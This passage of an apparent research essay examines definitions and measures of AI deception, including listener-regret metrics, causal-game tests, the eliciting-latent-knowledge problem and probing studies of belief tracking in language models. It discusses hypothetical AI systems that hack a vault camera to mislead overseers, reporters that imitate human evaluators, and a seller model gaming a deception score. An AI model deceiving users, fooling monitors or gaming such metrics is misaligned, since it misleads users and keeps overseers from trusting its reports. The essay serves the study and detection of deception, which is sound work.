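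The objection applies again if the evaluator asks a narrower question, such as only whether the ball is under the second cup. The spectator's probability for the correct answer, "no," falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so surprisal rises from 0.41 to 0.69 and the same act counts as deceptive. Avoiding narrow questions would let a system hide a deception among helpful statements, but if evaluators check every small question separately, nearly everything counts as deceptive.

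One fix is to limit the calculation to material questions, meaning those that the user asked or that affect a decision the user has to make. For the spectator, the material question is where the ball is, not whether it is under the second cup. Someone then has to decide which questions are material, and that brings back part of the outside theory of the user that the definition was meant to avoid. The evaluator could also use the system's model of the user to decide this, but that would excuse a system that misjudged what its user cared about.

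Another option is to include every question and weight each by its importance. This avoids a sharp boundary, but enough useful information could make up for a harmful falsehood, and the weights depend on someone's values. If the weights reflect the user's welfare, paternalism may also not count as deception. Sobel mentions a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to protect the patient, and he accepts that this can be deception even if it benefits the patient.

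Requiring a motive would separate the two teachers, but motives are difficult to establish. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behavior requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. To test any deception detector, researchers need clear examples of honest and deceptive models, and Smith and Chughtai consider the difficulty of designing such tests the field's main bottleneck. If deception required a motive, the rule-following repair assistant described earlier would also no longer count as deceptive.

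Replacing motive with benefit makes the test easier to apply, but it raises the baseline problem again. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender gets a payoff of 4 by sending a misleading signal. She would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms counts her as benefiting. But she would get 12 by sending a signal that conveyed nothing, so the misleading signal may well be an accident.

Restricting the calculation to material questions adds the least work, since an evaluator has to choose a question anyway. It works best if the evaluator fixes the list before seeing the system's answers and states each question in full. The two teachers still get the same verdict under this restriction, but that matters little for flagging outputs.

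### A listener model built by researchers

The weighting repair resembles a definition that doesn't use the speaker's beliefs at all. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception by how much worse off the listener is for having listened. They describe the conversation as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything relevant. The speaker is the agent. The hidden state includes the facts, the listener's beliefs about them, and the listener's assumptions about how the speaker behaves. After each message, the listener updates those beliefs and takes the action that looks best. The speaker's deceptiveness is the listener's regret:

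regret = (expected reward from acting on prior beliefs) − (expected reward after hearing the speaker)

A speaker counts as deceptive if the regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can be the result of the listener's decision ("task regret") or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs ("belief regret"). Belief regret is similar to Mariven's measure, but it uses the facts instead of the speaker's beliefs, and a listener specified by researchers instead of the speaker's model of the user.

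In one study, 50 people rated how deceptive a speaker was in a total of 1,500 interactions. Each interaction was a house sale, a nutrition consultation, or small talk between colleagues.

| Situation | Correlation with task regret | Correlation with belief regret | Correlation with both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

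Belief regret did better than task regret in every situation, which somewhat supports defining deception by beliefs. But consequences, which Mariven's definition ignores, also influenced people's judgments. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open whether it is deception when a listener's beliefs become slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the decision, as a student's might after a simplified lesson.

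Their 2025 paper, which introduced the belief misalignment measure, applies the approach to language models. It represents the world as a list of *k* facts, φ, each either true or false. For each fact, an utterance can state that it is true, state that it is false, or omit it. The naive listener takes any stated fact to be correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. In symbols, the measure is

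belief misalignment = (‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁) / n

where b_start and b_end are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, the double bars add up the errors over all the facts, and n is the number of things the speaker said.

The measure can detect implied claims. In one invented conversation, a support agent sells a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel." The customer ends up wrong about all three features. Abdulhai and colleagues give this a misalignment of 0.6, while a judge model that examined each statement for deception found none. Mariven's definition would also count the conversation as deceptive, provided that the agent knew the specifications and expected the customer to draw these conclusions.

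The paper's example of omission is less convincing. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a passionate team, and the paper attributes the score of 0.25 to these omissions. But according to the paper's own belief estimates, the donor was wrong about both points before the worker said anything. The score rose because, in the final estimate, the donor wrongly believed that the charity had high administrative costs and doubted its plan for a community kitchen, which the worker had described truthfully throughout. A measure that starts from the listener's prior beliefs does not penalize a speaker for leaving them uncorrected, and errors in the listener model seem to have obscured that limitation here.

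The published scores are also easy to misread because the paper rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores for the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and negative values meant that the buyer became better informed. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that changed nothing would score about 0.67, and the house-task average of 0.42 would mean that sellers, on average, left buyers closer to the truth. The paper's estimate that models deceive in about 26% of turns matches the average of a different measure, the judge model's statement-by-statement count.

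The scores are more useful for comparing models. In the house task, misalignment for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). In the nutrition task, misalignment for the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 0.44 to 0.13. Instruction tuning seems to make models more misleading when the task is to sell something and less misleading when accurate advice serves the task.

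The researchers then trained the smaller model to reduce its misalignment score in the house task. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, which strengthen behavior that earns a reward, and compared them with simpler training on example dialogues.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
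| Trained on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained with REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version, though the seller also became less successful at its task. Instructions to be truthful were much less reliable. The large instruction-tuned model scored 0.75 when Abdulhai and colleagues prompted it to be honest. The training result shows that a model can learn to score better according to a listener model, but not that human buyers would be better informed, because the researchers evaluated the trained seller with the same measure. A seller could also learn to lower its score by spreading the same damage over more turns. The measure divides by the number of utterances, so doubling the turns halves the score.

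### Belief and intention read from behavior

Another approach defines beliefs and intentions through choices, so it needs neither a listener model nor the system's internals. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) test a definition of this kind in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. It uses structural causal games, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs that also specify what would happen if part of the game were different. A signaler S deceives a target T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

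Belief here is behavioral, as described earlier. It depends on what T does and what T would do after observing that the claim was false. S intends an outcome if S would be willing to switch to some other policy with that outcome guaranteed anyway.

In the paper's war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and decides whether to attack, but wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In the resulting equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

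A weak S therefore defends and T holds back. T believes that S is strong, because T is acting as it would if it had seen a strong S, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. S intends T to hold back, because if T were certain not to attack, S would prefer the honest policy of retreating when weak. S also knows that it is weak, so all three conditions hold and S deceives T.

Under Mariven's definition, a weak S that defends is not deceiving T. T starts with a 10% probability that S is weak, and because both types defend, seeing S defend leaves it at 10%. A weak S that understands this expects T's surprisal to be 2.30 nats both before and after it defends. Under Sobel's comparison, defending is deceptive because retreating would have revealed that S is weak. Most people would probably call the bluff deceptive too, since a weak S defends only to hide its weakness. Someone who separates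 deception from concealment could reply that T still has exactly the right odds.

The definitions agree in the paper's other game, where T bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and S knows the answer. One time in ten, S can gain by making T bet on the wrong number. If S misreports in those cases, a T who understands the policy still gives each report a 90% chance of being true. After a misreport, T's probability for the true number falls from 1/3 to 1/10, so surprisal rises from 1.10 to 2.30 nats.

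Because this approach infers beliefs from choices, its verdicts can change with the stakes. Suppose that attacking a weak S were worth ten times as much to T and that S still always defended. T would then attack, since a 10% chance of 10 points is worth more than a 90% chance of 1. By the behavioral test, T would now believe that S is weak, even though T still thinks S is probably strong. A probability read from inside T would not change just because the stakes did.

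Whether S counts as intending to prevent an attack also depends on the alternative policy. Sahbane and colleagues compare always defending with the honest policy. If they compared it with always retreating instead, S would on average prefer to defend even with no risk of attack, because it is usually strong. The test would then find no intention to prevent an attack.

The researchers also used the definition in training. One method cut the link between S's action and T's decision, so that S could not learn to influence T. This produced honest behavior in the war game, but S learned nothing in the betting game, where it can score only by influencing T. The other method, called shielding, rejected only the policies that failed the deception test, and it found the best honest policy in both games. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and its test checks every possible situation, which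 is feasible in a game with few situations but not in open conversation.

For a chatbot, an evaluator would also need to know what the user decided and what the user would have decided after learning the truth. Small games could still help researchers check a readout of the system's own user model, because they can calculate what each player should believe and compare the readout with that.

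## How does this relate to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

Researchers can calculate the players' beliefs in a small game, but in a neural network they have to extract them. Extracting the system's own belief is the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK researchers worry most about getting a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The definition of deception also requires the system's prediction of what the user will believe, so a readout very like the human simulator would be useful for applying it.

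### The diamond and the hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses, because the plans that would stop a skilled thief are too complicated for people to follow. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos by how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict those ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

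A good rating doesn't guarantee that the diamond is safe. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera pointing at a picture of it, and people would rate the video highly. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that fools them all. But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond unless it represented the tampering in some way. That information is latent knowledge because it affects the prediction but doesn't appear in the video.

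The natural remedy is to attach a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" and outputs an answer. Researchers can train the reporter on simple break-ins, where people can work out what happened and label the correct answers. They hope it will also answer correctly about break-ins that people can't follow.

### Why two different reporters fit the same data

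To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack."

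A direct translator is a reporter that converts one net into the other. It finds the points that the predictor thinks contain the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for the answer of an idealized human:

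HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the human observes, s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what the human would observe in that history. The human weighs every history that would produce ω by how plausible it was beforehand, and answers from the resulting probabilities. A quiet night and a perfectly hidden theft produce the same ω, so the human gives the same answer in both cases. The direct translator's answer changes because the predictor's internal state differs between them.

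Both reporters give the same answers on the training data because the researchers chose break-ins that people understand and judge correctly. Training favors neither, since it adjusts a network to reduce its errors and neither reporter makes any. If the labels contain a few human mistakes, the human simulator copies them and fits the data better than the other reporter.

The human simulator may also be easier to learn. In the earlier post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Translating it into ordinary language might take another 10,000 bits, because the translation has to capture what the words mean. If the world model already predicts how people answer questions, a reporter that looks up this prediction might take only 1,000 bits. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism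 about generalization* also warns that a system is especially likely to learn to predict human answers if its task already requires predicting humans. The definition of deception applies only to systems with a user model, which are also the systems where this shortcut is most available.

The same ambiguity arises in training chatbots. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model trained on questions that its trainers can answer. The model earns the same reward whether it tells the truth or tells questioners what they already believe. If someone later asks it for an important insight, it might reply that all problems are the fault of that person's outgroup.

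Harder training examples rule out some human simulators, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault, hacks the camera, and then labels the recording. The camera has a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one that an ordinary observer wouldn't think to check. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right without being a direct translator. If AI assistants taught the labelers more, the reporter could imitate the better-informed labelers. It would still fail when the system's plan relied on something that none of them knew, such as an obscure property of transistors.

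Christiano nonetheless estimated about a 50% chance that ELK is solvable even in the worst case. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK work, invited solutions and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes, but *ELK prize results* gave counterexamples that could still defeat the main families of proposals.

### Deception as a gap between the reporters

ELK researchers want a direct translator and worry about training a human simulator by accident, whereas judging deception involves comparing the two. Suppose a guard is 80% confident that the diamond is safe, and the system expects the video to raise this to 97%. If the system itself puts the probability at 98%, the video lowers the guard's expected surprisal from 0.25 to 0.10 nats, and showing it is honest. If the system has hacked the camera and puts the probability at 2%, the same video raises expected surprisal from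 1.58 to 3.44 nats, and showing it is deceptive. The vault system also meets the condition in *a criteron for deception* that a system use its model of people to decide what to show them, because it selects plans by predicting how people will rate them.

A human simulator differs from a readout of the predicted user belief in two ways. It imitates the people who labeled the training data, who may know much more than the user. It also gives answers instead of probabilities, so if an output lowers the guard's confidence from 97% to 60%, the simulator might still answer "yes."

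A reporter that simulates a human could reuse the predictor's model of people or learn its own. Christiano and colleagues treat these as much the same problem, since both give wrong answers about the diamond. But the difference is important for defining deception, because only the reused model is the system's own model of its user. A reporter that learned about people separately is a listener model, even though it is attached to the system.

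A gap between the system's belief and the belief it predicts the user will have counts as deception only if the system's output widened it. The table shows what an evaluator would see after the hacked video, when the system puts the probability that the diamond is safe at 2% and predicts that the user puts it at 97%.

| Readout of the system's own belief | Readout of the predicted user belief | Values shown | Result |
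|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | 2% and 97% | The deception is visible |
| Faithful | Returns the system's own belief | 2% and 2% | The theft is visible, but the deception is not |
| Human simulator | Faithful | 97% and 97% | The theft and the deception are both invisible |
| Human simulator | Returns the system's own belief | 97% and 2% | There is a gap, but the video did not widen it, so the deception is missed |
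| Imitates an expert | Faithful | Depends on the expert | The deception is visible if the expert would have suspected a theft |

The worst case is when the readout of the system's own belief is a human simulator and the readout of the predicted user belief is faithful. The two readouts then agree, and their answers seem right to the evaluator because they match what a person would believe. The evaluator would see almost the same values if the diamond were safe. If only the user readout fails, the evaluator still learns that the diamond is probably gone and can ask the guard what she thinks. An evaluator with limited resources should therefore use most of them to check the readout of the system's own belief.

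Imitating an expert is a less complete failure. The system could still hide whatever the expert would miss, but its everyday deceptions of ordinary users would show up. A scheme in Christiano's earlier post could produce this result. It trains one network with two outputs, the first meant to give the true answer and the second to predict an ordinary person's answer. The two must agree on easy questions. On harder questions, the first output is trained on more careful labels, which people produce with extra footage and help from AI.

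Christiano asked which pair of outputs such training would favor. In his example, the intended pair takes 11,000 bits to describe. But once the network has a description of what words mean, it needs less information to describe how people use them. He estimated that this would save 10,000 bits, for a net total of 1,000. A pair in which both outputs predict the careful labelers would take 2,000, so a learner that favors short descriptions would choose the intended pair. The other pair would be useless for the definition of deception, because its two outputs would never differ. Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic," and the numbers are only illustrations. The scheme shows that asking for both beliefs at once could help a network learn the right one, but it doesn't guarantee it.

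### Whether the proposal avoids ELK

Researchers who take the user's beliefs from the system's own user model don't have to build a listener model. They still have to find out what the system itself believes, so they must solve all of ELK as one part of the proposal. Researchers with a direct translator could also detect the theft without a user model, by asking whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions about plain facts like this one, and left the definition of honesty for later.

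Comparing the readouts is useful when nobody knows what to ask. A capable system will represent many facts that its user doesn't know, and most of them will be harmless. An evaluator could run both readouts on a long list of questions and look for those where an output made the user's beliefs worse. This would identify the misleading parts of a long answer even if nobody suspected them beforehand, as long as the list included the right questions.

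A system that selects an output because it will mislead has to use both its own belief and its model of the user's belief. That gives researchers a reason to expect both somewhere in the activations, but not a way to tell which is which. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A researcher might find a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room, but in ordinary recordings, a neuron that represents "the human thinks there is a diamond" would behave identically. Both neurons would help the researcher judge deception, but only if they were labeled correctly. How each neuron interacts with others might help to tell them apart.

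The predictor may also form its belief about the diamond and its belief about what the human will think at different times. In another example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a thief tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the predictor has worked out that the tampering will succeed, it can conclude that the human will think the diamond is safe, before it works out whether the theft will happen. This is a counterexample to a training method that rewards reporters for relying on early steps of the predictor's computation, because the predictor can work out what the human will believe before it works out the truth. An evaluator who reads both beliefs too early could also find the system undecided about the diamond and underestimate the gap between them.

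### What feedback can and cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, the single-agent version of the influence diagrams described earlier, where the agent's answer is the decision and its reward is the payoff. A fact is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, so the diagram has no arrow from that fact to the reward. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers who have only the same reports can't directly reward it for being right about whether the sun was shining.

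Each agent has its own, possibly mistaken, diagram of the world. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ

Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own diagram. If a football referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, he is honest but not truthful.

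This standard of honesty is narrower than the definition of deception because it concerns only the agent's best guess. Suppose a repair assistant and its user both give a probability of 0.6 that a pump is faulty, and the assistant says flatly that it is. The answer is honest by this standard. But if the assistant expects the answer to raise the user's probability to 0.99, the user's expected surprisal rises from 0.67 to 1.85 nats, so the answer is deceptive. Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses because language models usually assert facts instead of giving probabilities.

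They first prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to identify the truth is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that developers could train honesty by rewarding correct answers, but the evaluator who gives the reward may be wrong.

Theorem 5.1 covers mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake when, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that some code contains a bug, but a 90% chance that the engineer grading its answer will call the code correct. Answering "correct" earns the reward 90% of the time, and answering "faulty" only 10%. If the engineer instead made random errors on 10% of programs, the honest answer, "faulty", would earn the reward 74% of the time and be the better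 choice.

According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator," which is a human simulator generalized to any kind of evaluator. An agent is robustly capable if it earns as much expected reward as possible under every condition considered. Much of the result follows from this definition, because an agent that contradicts a mistaken evaluator earns less reward. A real network might ignore a few bad labels. Developers can also reduce the problem, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, by penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better.

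Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favor the same behavior throughout training, but different behavior in that other situation. If the training method has no bias between agents that do equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof only needs to show that such an agent exists and fits the training data perfectly.

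The theorem gives no probability that this will happen. Real training tends to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and it might favor honest ones. But unless developers can show that it does, they have no guarantee of honesty, however good their labels are.

Both results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The problem would probably be harder with real evaluators and with an AI that uses concepts unfamiliar to people.

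Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect the reward only directly, not by changing something else that affects it. This excludes a chatbot that earns approval by changing its user's mind, which is a central case of deception. Theorem 5.2 doesn't have that restriction, so it is more relevant here.

In the proposal, the readout of the system's own belief corresponds to the agent in these theorems. The theorems concern training that depends only on behavior, but they can apply to a readout even though it uses activations. The reporter in the vault example also takes the predictor's internal state as input. If researchers train a readout only by marking its answers right or wrong, they are still judging it by behavior, and a human simulator can get the same marks. To avoid this, they would need feedback that depends on how the readout reaches its answer, or some other reason to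 prefer the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability to future work and offer no solution to ELK.

### Why asking users doesn't settle the other half

The readout of the predicted user belief has an important advantage because researchers can ask people what they believe. A guard who has seen the hacked video can't tell whether the diamond is safe, but she can report that she thinks it is. Her answer would be a labeling error in ELK, but it is a correct label for her belief. Researchers can collect such labels even for events that nobody involved understands. If they train and test the user readout on people who are wrong, they can rule out one that merely returns the truth.

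The labels are still imperfect, because asking the guard whether someone hacked the camera may make her suspect it for the first time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that different ways of asking people about their values interact differently with their biases, and the same is likely true of questions about their beliefs.

The larger problem is that people can report only what they believe, not what the system expects them to believe. The wary user, for example, raised the estimate of a fault to 0.6 after reading the inspection sentence, when the repair assistant had expected 0.1. If most users react like this, a readout trained on their answers will learn to output 0.6, provided the activations contain enough information about the conversation to predict it. The evaluator will then miss the deception, just as with a survey.

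Researchers want the system's prediction, but the training signal is what users report. Wherever the two differ predictably, the readout that best fits the reports will correct the system's errors instead of revealing them, a result analogous to Theorem 5.1. If the system's predictions are accurate throughout training, the data can't distinguish a readout of its user model from a separate predictor of users, which is the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2. The separate predictor could help show whether people are misled, but it would be a listener model.

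The system also might not represent beliefs in the form researchers are looking for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that forecasts events using unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. A chatbot could similarly predict that a reply will close a repair request without representing what the user will think about the pump. A readout trained on users' answers might still return a plausible probability, because the text of the conversation is enough to estimate one.

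To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases in which the system misjudges its user. With the wary users, a faithful readout should return the assistant's mistaken expectation of 0.1. Researchers would also need independent evidence of that expectation, such as the assistant choosing the sentence whenever it would gain from reassuring the user.

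## Do language models represent what other people believe?

A readout of the predicted user belief can work only if a model's activations contain information about what a person thinks, separate from what is true. Most of the evidence comes from short stories, because the researcher decides what each character sees and so knows what each one should believe. These experiments show that language models can track a character's beliefs separately from what is true in the story. However, much of the mechanism the models use for this also tracks things unrelated to minds, which affects what a readout could recover.

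### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers from their own knowledge wrongly says the box. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), children develop theory of mind, the ability to track other people's mental states, between about four and six years old.

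Larger language models do better at tasks about other people's beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found this in the Olmo2 family. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found a sharp change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Three models with 7 billion parameters could say what color Carol thinks the cup is, whichever painter acted last. A version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on the order, which suggests that it often repeated the last color.

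As *OmniToM* (2026) points out, a model may answer correctly without tracking what each person believes. Versions of the Sally story are common in training text, so a model may have learned the plot. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model fails to represent beliefs, either. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes tests in which small changes to a story caused errors, and attributes many of them to a poor grasp of the physical world. A model that doesn't know people can see into a transparent bag will misjudge what a character believes is in it, however well it represents beliefs. Researchers have therefore looked at models' activations.

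### A character's view and an all-knowing reader's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied this question early on in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

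Probes could predict the reader's view from many heads. For Noor's view, they did no better than chance on most heads but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Noor agrees with the reader if she saw the swap and disagrees if she didn't, so a probe has to combine what is in the pitcher with whether she saw the swap. These probes were linear, meaning they only added up weighted activations, and a linear probe cannot combine two separate facts in this way. The heads must therefore already have contained the result, or something close to it.

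Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They steered the model by adding a fixed pattern of changes, called a direction, to the activations of selected heads, and asked it what the character believed. The table gives the share of correct answers when the character's belief was true, the share when it was false, and the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

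| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, "the character accepts this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, "the character accepts this and the reader rejects it" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, "the character accepts this and the reader rejects it" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

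Steering doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, which is good evidence that these activations affect its answers. The second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, also improved on false beliefs, but mostly at the expense of its accuracy on true beliefs, and it got both versions right hardly more often. The useful direction was the contrast between the character's view and the reader's, not the character's view alone. A general signal that some information is out of date might have the same effect.

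*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes for the character's beliefs worked better on larger models and on those further trained to follow instructions. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the successful ones were not just memorizing examples.

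The researchers also varied the prompt in four ways that left the character's belief unchanged. They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, spelled out what the character had believed at the start, added ten random tokens (short pieces of text), or added an irrelevant statement from another story. These changes could still lower the probes' accuracy on the character's belief. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reported that the probes were sensitive even to changes that should have helped.

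*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that models represent an all-knowing reader's view much more stably than another person's belief. This is a problem for judging deception, which requires both the system's own belief and its model of the user's belief. A readout might keep identifying the first correctly while its result for the second changed with the phrasing. An evaluator would then reach different verdicts on two outputs that mean the same thing.

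### Looking back to what a character saw

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not how the model produces or uses it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then output what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

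To answer a question about Bob and the jar, the model takes four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the jar and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the jar to the position of the word "beer." These copies act as an address, and the drink's own label sits beside them.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the labels for Bob and the jar to the last position in the prompt, where it will produce its answer. These copies act as a pointer. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and bring back the label "first drink."
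4. It uses "first drink" as a second pointer and fetches the word "beer."

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. They tested the last step with two stories. The correct answer was "coffee" for one and "tea" for the other, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. They copied the activations at the last position from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so that position already contained the word itself. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer," which is wrong for both stories. This happened because the copied activations contained only the label "first drink," and the first drink in the "coffee" story was beer.

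Another lookback handles what characters see. If a sentence in the story establishes that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model attaches a label to that sentence. Later positions match their own copy of the label to the original, roughly between layers 24 and 31, and retrieve information about Bob. The model can then answer that Carla believes the jar contains beer. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, though it is probably Bob's order label.

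They found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is several times larger. They analyzed only stories whose questions the models answered correctly, so their account explains how models succeed but not why models sometimes fail.

If beliefs work this way, a model need not store "Carla believes the jar contains beer" anywhere. Before someone asks what Carla believes, the activations contain labels and addresses from which the model can work out the answer. An evaluator who reads the activations then may find only the information needed to work out the belief. Asking the model would make it work out the belief, but would not show that it had done so while writing its original reply.

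### Heads that detect an outdated view

Lookbacks resemble the way models track objects in stories where the characters don't disagree, so the process may involve nothing specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates this by comparing beliefs with outdated information that isn't anyone's belief.

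In the belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third task uses Python code. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

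The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to another and measured how this shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers. To find heads that respond to divergence, meaning a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, they paired prompts with the same correct answer.

Suppose that in one story, a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it. In a second story, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She should think it is on Elm Avenue in both. If an attention head encodes that answer, copying its output from the first story to the second should change nothing. If it encodes that Alice's view is outdated, the model's answer should shift toward Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be in the second story. A group of heads, mostly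 in layers 29 to 35, produced this shift.

A largely separate group of heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When the two prompts differed in both divergence and answer, the sum of a head's effects in the two simpler comparisons predicted its effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it.

The model also used the divergence heads in the other two tasks. Across all the heads in Qwen, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.90 with those for code. The researchers selected 22 heads that responded to divergence in the belief stories. For each task, they calculated the difference between these heads' average outputs in outdated and up-to-date cases, and used it as a direction for steering the model on belief stories.

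The researchers measured the results in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word, and compared them with the effect of a random direction of the same size. The direction from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, which multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by about a billion. The direction from photographs shifted it by 23.2 logits, and the one from Python code by 15.6. Reversing each direction reversed its effect.

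The transfer was weaker the other way. On photograph stories, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had only 23%. On code, the belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the effect of the code direction. The tasks therefore share part of the signal, but part of it may be specific to each task.

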